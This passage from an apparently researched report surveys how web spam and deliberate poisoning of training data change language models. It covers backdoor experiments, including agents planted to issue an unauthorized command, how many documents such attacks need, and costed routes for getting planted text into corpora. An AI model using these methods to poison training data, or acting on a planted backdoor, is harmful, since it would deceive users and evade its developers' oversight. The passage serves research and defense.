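Models also make false statements about subjects that spammers have not written about. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that some of these errors follow from calibration. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model cannot infer from a general rule.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus give a fact that appears nowhere else in it. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of any further birthday statements from the same source should then be facts missing from the corpus. A calibrated model must leave roughly that much probability for unseen facts, but it can't tell which are true. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so almost all of that probability goes to false statements. In simplified form,

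$$\text{hallucination rate} \geq \frac{\text{facts seen exactly once}}{\text{all fact statements}} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small terms}$$

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It showed that producing only valid statements is harder than recognizing them. A model generates errors at least about twice as often as its probabilities misclassify statements as valid or erroneous, apart from small corrections and miscalibration.

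Both proofs assume that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear more than once. If the text contains errors, the same reasoning implies that there is no statistical reason for a model to avoid repeating a falsehood that appears 700 times. Kalai and colleagues mention such errors under the heading "garbage in, garbage out" but do not analyze them formally.

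Errors about rare facts should also vary more across repeated answers than errors copied from spam. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and a user who repeats a question can notice that kind of uncertainty. But a model that had learned the advertiser's template would name brand A most of the time, so checking its answers for agreement would make the falsehood look more reliable.

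Spam could add to the first kind of error as well. If a spammer publishes a million fake reviews, each with a different invented test result, almost every result appears only once. A model calibrated to that text would learn to invent test results.

Deduplication can make a true fact rare in the training data. If a product's noise level appears only in a press release that 50 sites reprinted, removing the copies leaves a single statement of it. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) confirms in simulations that hallucination rises roughly in line with the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved hallucination in some cases but made calibration worse. Repeating accurate text can therefore be useful, but a spammer's repetition boosts an advertisement in a similar way.

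### Effects of instruction tuning

The log-loss argument applies to pretraining and to instruction tuning that uses the same loss on example answers, but not to later training that rewards preferred answers. OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The pretrained version and the one tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated. The third, tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, was significantly miscalibrated. Models tuned on preferences or rewards were typically overconfident, so a model that gave brand A a 70% probability before such tuning might recommend it without reservation afterward.

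Preference training may also hide disagreement in the training text. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes models trained on various mixtures of text reflecting different groups' values. When the mixture was balanced, the models' confidence fell below 0.25 after tuning on example answers alone, but stayed at about 0.7 to over 0.9 when the training included direct preference optimization (DPO). The questions were about values, so the figures may not apply to facts about products.

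According to Kalai and colleagues, most benchmarks encourage guessing because "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer. They propose telling the model to answer only above a stated confidence and penalizing mistakes. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer would lose one point. That would discourage guesses about rarely mentioned birthdays, but a model that is 70% confident in brand A would still answer, expecting to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. The penalty helps only if graders know that A is wrong. Training on graded answers has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which graders can recognize more easily than a false claim about an obscure blender.

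### Filtering and calibration

No published study appears to have removed spam from a pretraining corpus and measured the effect on calibration. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, comparing models trained on different web corpora mixed with code and reference text. One comparison is between FineWeb-Edu and the more loosely filtered RefinedWeb.

FineWeb-Edu had mixed effects on accuracy and on the correlation between accuracy and confidence. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, it raised the accuracy of models with 240 million parameters by 5.0 percentage points but lowered the correlation from 0.68 to −0.12. In models with a billion parameters, it lowered accuracy by 4.4 points and raised the correlation by 0.16. On science questions, it improved accuracy at both sizes and slightly weakened the correlation.

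This correlation is a poor measure of calibration, because a model that was 30 points too confident on every benchmark would still have a correlation of 1. The sentence tests included only four benchmarks, so one unusual result could change the correlation greatly. FineWeb-Edu's filter removes far more than spam, and none of the 20 benchmarks was about consumer products.

Researchers could test this directly by training two identical models, one on the full corpus and one on the same corpus with its spam replaced by an equal number of tokens from other pages. The test questions would need to have measured answers, such as the noise levels of appliances, and to cover products with both high and low values of *s*. The researchers would also have to test the models before instruction tuning, which could hide or exaggerate any difference in calibration.

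## Poisoning experiments and how few documents they need

Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. An advertiser who publishes 700 pages praising brand A, by contrast, is trying to reach shoppers and search engines, and any effect on a language model is a side effect. Researchers study poisoning by adding their own text to a corpus before training a model on it. The results also help in judging how much ordinary spam it would take to change a model by accident.

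A poisoner can have one of three aims. The first is to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, usually a phrase that nobody would type by chance. The second is to change the model's beliefs or preferences about a subject, which affects everyone who asks about it. The third is to make the model's output worse in general.

A commercial spammer would want to change a chatbot's preferences so that it recommends a client's product, such as a blender. A backdoor would be nearly useless for this because no shopper would type the trigger. Degrading the chatbot's output wouldn't sell anything either, although activists who feed junk to AI crawlers hope to do that. Most of the research is about backdoors, so its best-known result doesn't directly address changing preferences.

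### About 250 documents at every size

That result comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given computing budget. The largest model therefore trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice that amount of text per parameter, so the smallest corpus had 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus and ran every combination three times, training 72 models in all.

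The planted behavior was harmless. The model was supposed to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success because the text was then noticeably garbled. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the backdoor did not work.

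The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet poisoning it took no more documents. In earlier studies, researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, often 0.1%. The table compares that assumption with a fixed number of documents, using the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Corpus size (tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
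|---|---|---|
| 12 billion (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 40 billion (2-billion-parameter model) | 0.00105% | 24,000 |
| 140 billion (7-billion-parameter model) | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 260 billion (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 15 trillion (the size of FineWeb) | 0.0000028% | 8.9 million |

The last row is only arithmetic, since Souly and colleagues trained nothing on a corpus of that size.

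In the main series of runs, larger models were trained on larger corpora. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the text partly separate the two effects, but only over a fourfold range. A second experiment tested the effect of clean text more directly. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

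The pattern was similar when they poisoned the fine-tuning of a finished model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The formula they fitted to those runs is

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where *n* is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. If *n* grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the β needed for a given success rate rises by only three or four. That is why the title says "near-constant" rather than "constant". The researchers warn that other formulas might fit the same points equally well.

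Anthropic, which took part in the study, says in its summary that the finding covers only simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviors. A model can learn to write gibberish after a certain phrase without learning anything about the world, and more complicated behaviors may need more examples.

### A harder behavior

One such behavior is an unauthorized command from an AI agent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made a model issue a particular command when working on a user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, followed by full instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, both on clean data. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

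With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the attack's success depended greatly on the trigger. In the largest of the three models, which had 4 billion parameters, a kind of text that can occur naturally in a user's request triggered the poisoned behavior on 92.7% of prompts, while a rare string hidden in the material the agent was reading did so on only 10.5%. The natural trigger worked less often in the smaller models, on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest and 51.9% in the middle one, although all three were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text.

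Hu and colleagues also reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens that were enough for a gibberish backdoor at every model size. With the rare string as the trigger, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts, and it never appeared without the trigger. That figure comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so the result mainly shows that the backdoor had not entirely disappeared. The two studies also measured success at different points, since Souly and colleagues tested their main models before any instruction tuning. Even so, it should not be assumed that 250 documents are enough to implant any behavior an attacker might want.

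### Which behaviors survive later training

A planted behavior matters to the public only if it survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this with four planted behaviors in models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then tuned it on clean example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers.

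| Planted behavior | Trigger | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Persisted |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Did not measurably persist |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false claim | No | Persisted |

Gibberish also persisted when only 0.001% of the tokens, about a million, were poisoned. Zhang and colleagues did not test the other behaviors at lower rates.

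The experiment in the last row of the table is the closest to what a spammer would want. The researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Nile or the Yangtze is longer. They wrote 50 questions for each pair, using 40 for training and 10 for testing. The poisoned models favored the side the poisoning promoted more often than the clean models did, for both products and facts. The test compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so it measured preference, not how often a model would recommend the product in a normal conversation.

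If the researchers divided the poison evenly over the 100 pairs, each pair had about a million tokens. That is about 900 articles at 1,100 tokens each, the typical length on a link seller's network, and it is not an extraordinary amount of spam for one product. But each planted text answered the kind of question the researchers later asked, while a spam article often mentions a product only in passing. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the size of the corpus, so their results can't show whether a preference needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus.

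Later training removes some behaviors much more easily than others. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, the direct opposite of the one behavior that failed to persist. Souly and colleagues found something similar with their language-switching backdoor, whose success rate fell almost to zero when they trained Pythia on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers. For a poisoned GPT-3.5, 50 to 100 such examples were enough to weaken the backdoor considerably. In the study of AI agents, the clean training was unrelated to the planted command, and the attack's success rate barely changed, from 92.0% after the first stage to 92.7% after the last.

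Later training plausibly works best when it happens to cover the planted behavior. Developers train models against harmful answers, but they have little reason to train a model against preferring one brand of printer. However, Graf and colleagues found that ordinary instruction tuning removed more of a planted preference in larger models than in smaller ones. The trend for the agent's backdoor was the opposite, so results about backdoors may be a poor guide to preferences in large models.

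### Medical misinformation

False medical claims are a more serious example of changed beliefs. Alber and colleagues published a study of them in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the researchers replaced or added text so that medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful responses to adversarial prompts then increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon on the team, told NYU Langone that models "heavily rely on unverified training data".

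Backdoors can also go undetected in ordinary tests, because the tests don't contain the trigger. The poisoned agents, for example, did as well as clean ones on general benchmarks and ordinary command-line tasks.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relations between, for example, drugs and diseases. According to the review, this check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The 81.3% figure depends on how common harmful answers were in the test. If they made up half of it, the check wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless answers. At that rate, a hospital whose model is usually right would get many false alarms.

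The approach needs a trustworthy database to compare against. Medicine has several, but nobody maintains a similar record of which blender is quietest.

### Why a trigger is easier to plant than a belief

The mixture formula for spam's share of a context helps explain the fixed number. Suppose a poisoner plants *P* documents containing some phrase, and the phrase also occurs in ordinary documents, at a rate of *k* for every billion tokens in a corpus of *N* billion. The planted documents' share of all the documents with that phrase is

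$$s = \frac{P}{P + kN}$$

If a trigger occurs nowhere else, *k* is zero and *s* is 100%, however large the corpus becomes. Additional clean text contains nothing about the trigger, so it doesn't compete with the planted documents. The model still has to see the trigger often enough to learn what follows it, which may be why 100 documents failed.

Unlike a rare trigger, an existing product is already discussed on other pages. If a 12-billion-token corpus contains 50 independent pages about a blender, 250 planted pages make up 83% of the total. A 260-billion-token corpus with the same mix of subjects would contain about 1,080 independent pages, reducing the planted share to 19%. To keep the same share, the poisoner would have to add pages in proportion to the corpus. On this reasoning, poisoning a common belief takes a fixed share of the pages about it, while a rare trigger takes a fixed number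 of documents. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have repeated the experiment of Souly and colleagues with beliefs instead of triggers.

*Layer of Truth*, the continued-pretraining experiment on selected facts, supports part of this claim. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%.

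In the same experiment, common, concrete facts shifted more than specialized ones. This finding doesn't fit as well, because the original training text must have contained many more true statements about the common facts. The continued training consisted entirely of statements about the selected facts, which may explain the result, since well-known facts didn't get the extra support they would get from the rest of the corpus in pretraining.

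More documents also bring diminishing returns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts. The model accepted 8% of them after one document per fact, 28% after 100 documents and 32% after 500. Unlike the gibberish backdoor, the false facts did not work reliably at any number of documents in this range.

### Beliefs that don't reach decisions

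A model that repeats a false claim may not act on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight models on false statements about capital cities, using 1,000 for each false capital. In direct comparisons of the false capital with the true one, the models preferred the false one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

The researchers then used the models' knowledge in a game. A simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using only a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities. The program picked the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with models given false training than with models given the same amount of true training.

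The game accounts for some of this gap, since its rules correct any single wrong answer. But the gap was already present in the individual answers. On a question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favored the answer matching the false capital on 42% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models. The model had learned to complete a sentence about the capital much more thoroughly than to use the information.

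Training on false answers also caused mistakes with no obvious connection to the planted capital. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 fell by 26 points, while its choices of the planted capital rose by only 10. A mixture of true and false answers could lead the model to choose a third city.

Getting a chatbot to repeat "brand A is the quietest" might therefore do less for a spammer's sales than it seems, because the chatbot may not rely on the claim when it compares products for a customer. Asking a model about the planted fact is also an inadequate test for developers. Tian and Rizoiu found that further training on true statements restored the correct answers but not the decisions based on them.

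### When ordinary spam could act as poison

None of these experiments used commercial spam, so its effect has to be inferred. Spam is most likely to work like poison when its subject is rare elsewhere, its pages agree with one another, and enough of them survive filtering. A new dietary supplement might have 250 pages from its seller and only ten independent ones. Its name would then work much like a trigger, since 96% of the pages about it would come from the seller, and adding a trillion tokens about other subjects would not change that share.

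One seller's spam has less influence when many other sellers are also spamming. Suppose 250 spam pages call brand A the quietest blender and 250 independent pages accurately name brand B. If 20 other sellers then publish 100 pages each for their own brands, the shares of pages naming A and B both fall from 50% to 10%. More spam therefore makes it harder for any one spammer to control the answer, but it doesn't make the answer more accurate.

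It is unknown whether 250 pages of natural-looking promotion would be enough. The poisoned documents in these studies were all clear examples of what the model was meant to learn, while ten spam pages about a supplement may make ten different claims. A spammer who varies only the wording would come closer to a poisoner's consistency and be more likely to get past deduplication.

Tian and Rizoiu tested real text whose writers weren't trying to poison a model. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, 183 people in New South Wales faced legal action of various kinds, and police charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The researchers continued training a model on text that included 100 passages from such posts, or 1.76% of the additional text. They then asked the model for summaries, opinions and briefings about the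 fires.

In 15 of 36 answers, the model asserted that there had been arson arrests. Models trained on corrected posts did so in 3 of 36, and those trained on neutral text in one. Thirteen of the 15 answers were to prompts that didn't mention arson. Some answers repeated the story without the inflated figure of 183, so a search for that number would have missed them.

This is good evidence that ordinary misleading text can change a model's answers without a trigger or a poisoner. It is weaker evidence of how much such text would be needed in pretraining, where 1.76% of a trillion tokens would be 17.6 billion. The posts also came at the end of training, which probably increased their effect.

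### Damage to a model's output in general

Degraded output seems to depend on the share of poisoned text, not on the number of documents. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on corpora with different poisoned shares and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law:

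$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here ε is the poisoned share of the corpus, and *C* and *a* depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. If the number of poisoned documents stays the same while the corpus grows from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens, ε falls by a factor of about 22. The damage would fall by the same factor if *a* = 1, and by a factor of about 470 if *a* = 2. Someone trying to worsen a model's overall performance would therefore have to add more poisoned documents as the corpus grows.

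The researchers mainly wanted to know why *a* was not a whole number. In a simple theory it should be 2. A small amount of poison moves the model's parameters away from their best values by a distance proportional to ε, and because the loss is flat at its minimum, it rises only in proportion to the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues proved that a fractional exponent requires something less smooth. In their simplified, exactly solvable model, rare examples carry much of the useful information, so limiting the influence of extreme examples reduces the damage from poison but loses some of that information. The best compromise between limiting damage and keeping information produces a fractional exponent.

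In that simplified model, the exponent also depends on the amount of data per parameter. It is *q*/(*q* + 2) with a moderate amount and 2 − 2/*q* with abundant data, where a smaller *q* means that extreme examples are more common. For *q* = 4, the exponents are 0.67 and 1.5, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage by 37% with moderate data and by 65% with abundant data. It is uncertain how closely this describes a real language model, because the link rests on an assumption about training that the researchers support with measurements but do not prove.

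### Defenses during and after training

Defenders can rewrite the training text, retrain the model, edit its parameters, or check what it produces. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes having a language model rewrite every sample before fine-tuning, which reduced the effect of poisoned samples with and without triggers. Rewriting suits backdoors well because the rewriting model may drop an odd phrase that has no meaning to preserve. A false recommendation does have a meaning, so rewriting may preserve it. When Graf and colleagues put several kinds of planted text through a rewriting step like those used for pretraining data, the gibberish disappeared but about two-thirds of the planted beliefs remained.

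Further training on clean text is simpler, but its results vary. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, more clean pretraining weakened the language-switching backdoor only slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through training. The researchers drew no general rule because they had only three such cases.

Defenders can also suppress a backdoor by editing the model, which avoids retraining. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compare a model's internal activity with and without the trigger to find a direction associated with the backdoor. They then adjust the model's parameters to suppress that direction, while protecting the parameters involved in refusing harmful requests. Their method had the lowest average attack success of the defenses they compared, and it changed the model's abilities and safety very little.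 The method requires the defender to already know the trigger.

Hu and colleagues favor checking an agent's commands before they run, for instance by having a person confirm risky ones. Defenders don't need to know the trigger for this to work, because the agent must eventually issue the command. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own training runs at several poisoning rates, to learn which backdoors survive and to test detection methods.

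A planted product preference is hard for nearly all of these defenses to counter. It has no trigger to remove, and recommending a printer is not a forbidden action that a monitor could block. The most direct check would be to compare the model's recommendations with independent product tests, but many obscure products have none.

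## Tracing planted text from web page to corpus

In most poisoning experiments, researchers put their text straight into the training data, but an outsider has to get the text onto a web page, wait for a crawler to save the page, and hope the filters keep the text. Spammers already place text through channels such as expired domains, comment sections and advertisements.

### Expired domains and timed edits

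Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker could sometimes be sure of getting planted content into a training set. They studied ten image collections, most with captions. Their maintainers publish only web addresses and labels or captions, to avoid the cost and legal risk of storing the images, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain has expired, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address.

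An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. To find out whether people still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also swapped images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. With 1,000 swapped images for each of ten targets, the model mislabeled six of the ten.

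The researchers found no sign that anyone had used this method. In the collection they could check most closely, the one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who returned an advertisement for every image request.

Text corpora made from Common Crawl are less exposed because the archive stores the page itself, so a later buyer of the domain can't change the stored copy. The buyer can still affect future crawls, since the domain's old links also raise its centrality score.

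Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on copies of it that are published twice a month. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is present when an article is copied stays in that copy even if somebody reverts it an hour later. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when the copying program would reach a given article. From records of how long past vandalism lasted, they estimated that an attacker who made a timed edit to every English article would get 6.5% of the edits into a copy. Across the languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits, and their estimates don't account for the bans that so many bad edits would bring.

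The maintainers of six image collections have since published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each image. The researchers added an option to the most popular download tool that rejects any image whose hash has changed. The check stops the attack but also discards many images that a site has merely resized or compressed. In one older collection, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched their original hashes.

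The researchers recommended copying Wikipedia articles in random order or holding each copy back while trusted editors correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem.

Neither remedy works for Common Crawl, which has no trusted earlier version of each page and no editors. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting content only if it appears on many sites, but a spammer with a network of blogs can publish the same text on all of them.

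### From a comment to the corpus

Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 model. Graf and colleagues therefore asked whether an attacker could use the rest of the web by posting comments on other people's pages. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances of getting through each stage:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{text extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

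They started with 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and looked for signs of a comment section. In their saved copies of the pages that had one, they replaced the real comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the extraction program and filters used for Dolma 3.

| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
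| The planted comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of the pages, so the overall chance is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Deduplication removed nothing further, because it compares whole documents and the pages around the comments differed.

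Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. The filters score whole pages, so a short comment under a good article is usually kept or discarded along with the article. The filters are public, so an attacker can test text against them and refine it before posting, but when Graf and colleagues tried several rounds of this, survival did not improve significantly. Whole-page scoring may also explain this result.

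### How many comments an attacker would need

If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a simple backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found, an attacker targeting randomly chosen pages would need about 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts. Most of those pages have no comment section, and an attacker would skip them. On a page that does take comments, the chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so 250 inclusions would take about 6,300 successful comments. At the 0.15 cents per comment estimated earlier for automated posting, they would cost about $10.

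The real number is probably much higher. The estimate starts from pages that Common Crawl had already saved, but an attacker needs the crawler to return after the comment is posted and before a moderator deletes it. Graf and colleagues' successful posts were all on their own test sites, which ran WordPress with its default settings. They acknowledge that live sites may have defenses against automated posting that don't show in a saved page. If such defenses stopped 99% of comments, the attacker would need about 630,000 attempts, which is still within the claimed capacity of spammers' posting software.

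Many comment sections also require an account. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, had a form that anyone could use without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the overall chance from 0.13% to 0.03% and raise the number of randomly chosen pages to about 820,000. That may be too strict, because spam software can open accounts by itself.

Comments are also much shorter than the documents in the backdoor experiments. At about 50 tokens each, 250 comments would supply 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in those experiments. Nobody has tested whether 250 short comments surrounded by unrelated text would plant a backdoor. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would have to post over 200,000 comments to get the required 8,400 or so into the corpus.

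Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067%, but the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second a share of the documents left after filtering. Since filters discard most pages, the documents open to comments must make up more than 0.13% of the final corpus. To poison them all, though, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows it, about 68 million pages in a crawl of two billion.

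### Other pipelines and real planted text

The estimate comes from one pipeline, and others keep very different shares of pages. Zhang and colleagues, who traced junk aimed at AI crawlers, ran unfiltered Common Crawl pages through three public pipelines. C4's kept 15.3% of them, FineWeb's 8.7% and DCLM's 0.2%. If pages with comments were kept at the same rates, getting 250 comments into the corpus would require posting about 1,600 under C4's pipeline and 125,000 under DCLM's. Losing comments in extraction would raise both numbers.

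The extraction program also affects whether planted text reaches the corpus. Dolma 3's developers used Resiliparse, which tends to keep more of a page than other extraction programs. In *WCXB* (2026), a comparison of such programs, Resiliparse kept 22.8% of the snippets it should have left out, compared with 6.6% for Trafilatura, which FineWeb's pipeline uses.

Some evidence suggests that simulations of this kind can predict what ends up in a real corpus. Two of the crawls behind FineWeb contained 36 pages from the crawler trap that Zhang and colleagues studied. At the 3.0% survival rate they had measured, about one page should have reached the corpus, and they found exactly one. Its timestamp matched that of the Common Crawl copy to the second. But one page out of 36 is also consistent with a true rate from under 0.1% to about 14%.

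A larger real example is Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin propaganda sites tracked in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a full list of its pages, which makes them easy to collect.

A page's presence in the archive did not guarantee that a model learned its text. DFRLab gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of articles that Common Crawl had saved before the model's training cutoff. The model completed one article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word; Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation, which had nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages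 before training, but the test can't confirm this because a model can also learn from text that it can't recite.

### Why advertisements fail

An advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of reputable sites, but this is not an easier way to plant text than posting comments, because Common Crawl doesn't capture most advertisements. They are usually programmatic, meaning that an automated auction picks the advertisement while the page is loading. Common Crawl saves the page's code without running the auction scripts, so it saves an empty slot.

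Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, most of the rest were impossible to classify, and none contained a text advertisement.

A crawler that runs scripts captures little more ad text. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, 76% of the ad slots filled with a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but that text was Google's suggested search topics and stray code, with nothing from an advertiser.

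The test left out affiliate links, sponsored articles and other advertising placed by the site's owner. These have no such barrier. DFRLab found the same difference among sites linked to Chinese public relations firms. Common Crawl had saved no text from the articles the lab checked, because scripts load them, but it had saved the paid press releases on those sites. Llama could complete one release, about a Chinese state television documentary, almost word for word. A spammer is therefore more likely to reach a training corpus with a paid article than with a banner ad.

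### What rewriting removes

Graf and colleagues tested how rewriting affected pages that had already passed every filter. They planted four kinds of text, modeled on an earlier study of whether poisoning survives later training, and had GPT-4o mini rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
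| An instruction repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| The trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, but without the trigger they no longer form a backdoor. Commercial spam would probably survive about as often as the brand claims, since it also consists mostly of ordinary sentences.

### Effects on trained models

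To test how planted brand claims affect a model, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, using about 40 tokens per parameter. They used three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers favoring the first brand, planted 40 of them and kept 20 for testing. They counted a model as preferring the promoted brand if it gave the favorable answer a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped.

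Models trained on clean text preferred the promoted brand 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, before and after instruction tuning on clean examples.

| Parameters | 0.001% planted, before tuning | 0.001% planted, after tuning | 0.1% planted, before tuning | 0.1% planted, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
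| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lowest rate, the effect before tuning grew with model size, probably because larger models also trained on more planted text, from about 26,000 tokens for the smallest to about 520,000 for the largest. Results at an intermediate rate of 0.01% help separate the effect of the amount of planted text from the effect of its share of the corpus. At that rate, the 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, and its preference rose by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model trained on about 280,000 planted tokens at a tenth of that rate, and its preference rose by 11.1 points.

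The effect followed the amount of planted text more closely than its share of the corpus. This is some evidence against the earlier inference that changing a preference takes a fixed share of the pages on a subject, but the larger model may learn more from each example. The corpus may also have contained few direct comparisons of these brands, in which case the planted answers had little competition.

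After instruction tuning, most of the effect disappeared in the larger models. The 2.3 points left in the largest one could easily be chance, because there were only 20 test questions per pair of brands. The gains at the other two rates were similar, at 3.3 and 2.6 points, but all three comparisons use the same clean model, so an unusually low score for that model would inflate all three gains.

Those results come from text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. The researchers also removed the labels, so that the text looked more like an ordinary comment. Before tuning, the effect at the 0.1% rate was about as large as with the labels. After tuning, the largest model scored 0.3 points below the clean one.

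At 50 tokens per comment, even the lowest rate would take about 10,400 comments (520,000 tokens) in the final corpus, which would mean posting about 260,000. The largest model tested is tiny by commercial standards. If the trend continued, ordinary instruction tuning would erase even more of the preference in a large assistant, but no one has repeated the experiment at that size.

### Defenses in the data pipeline

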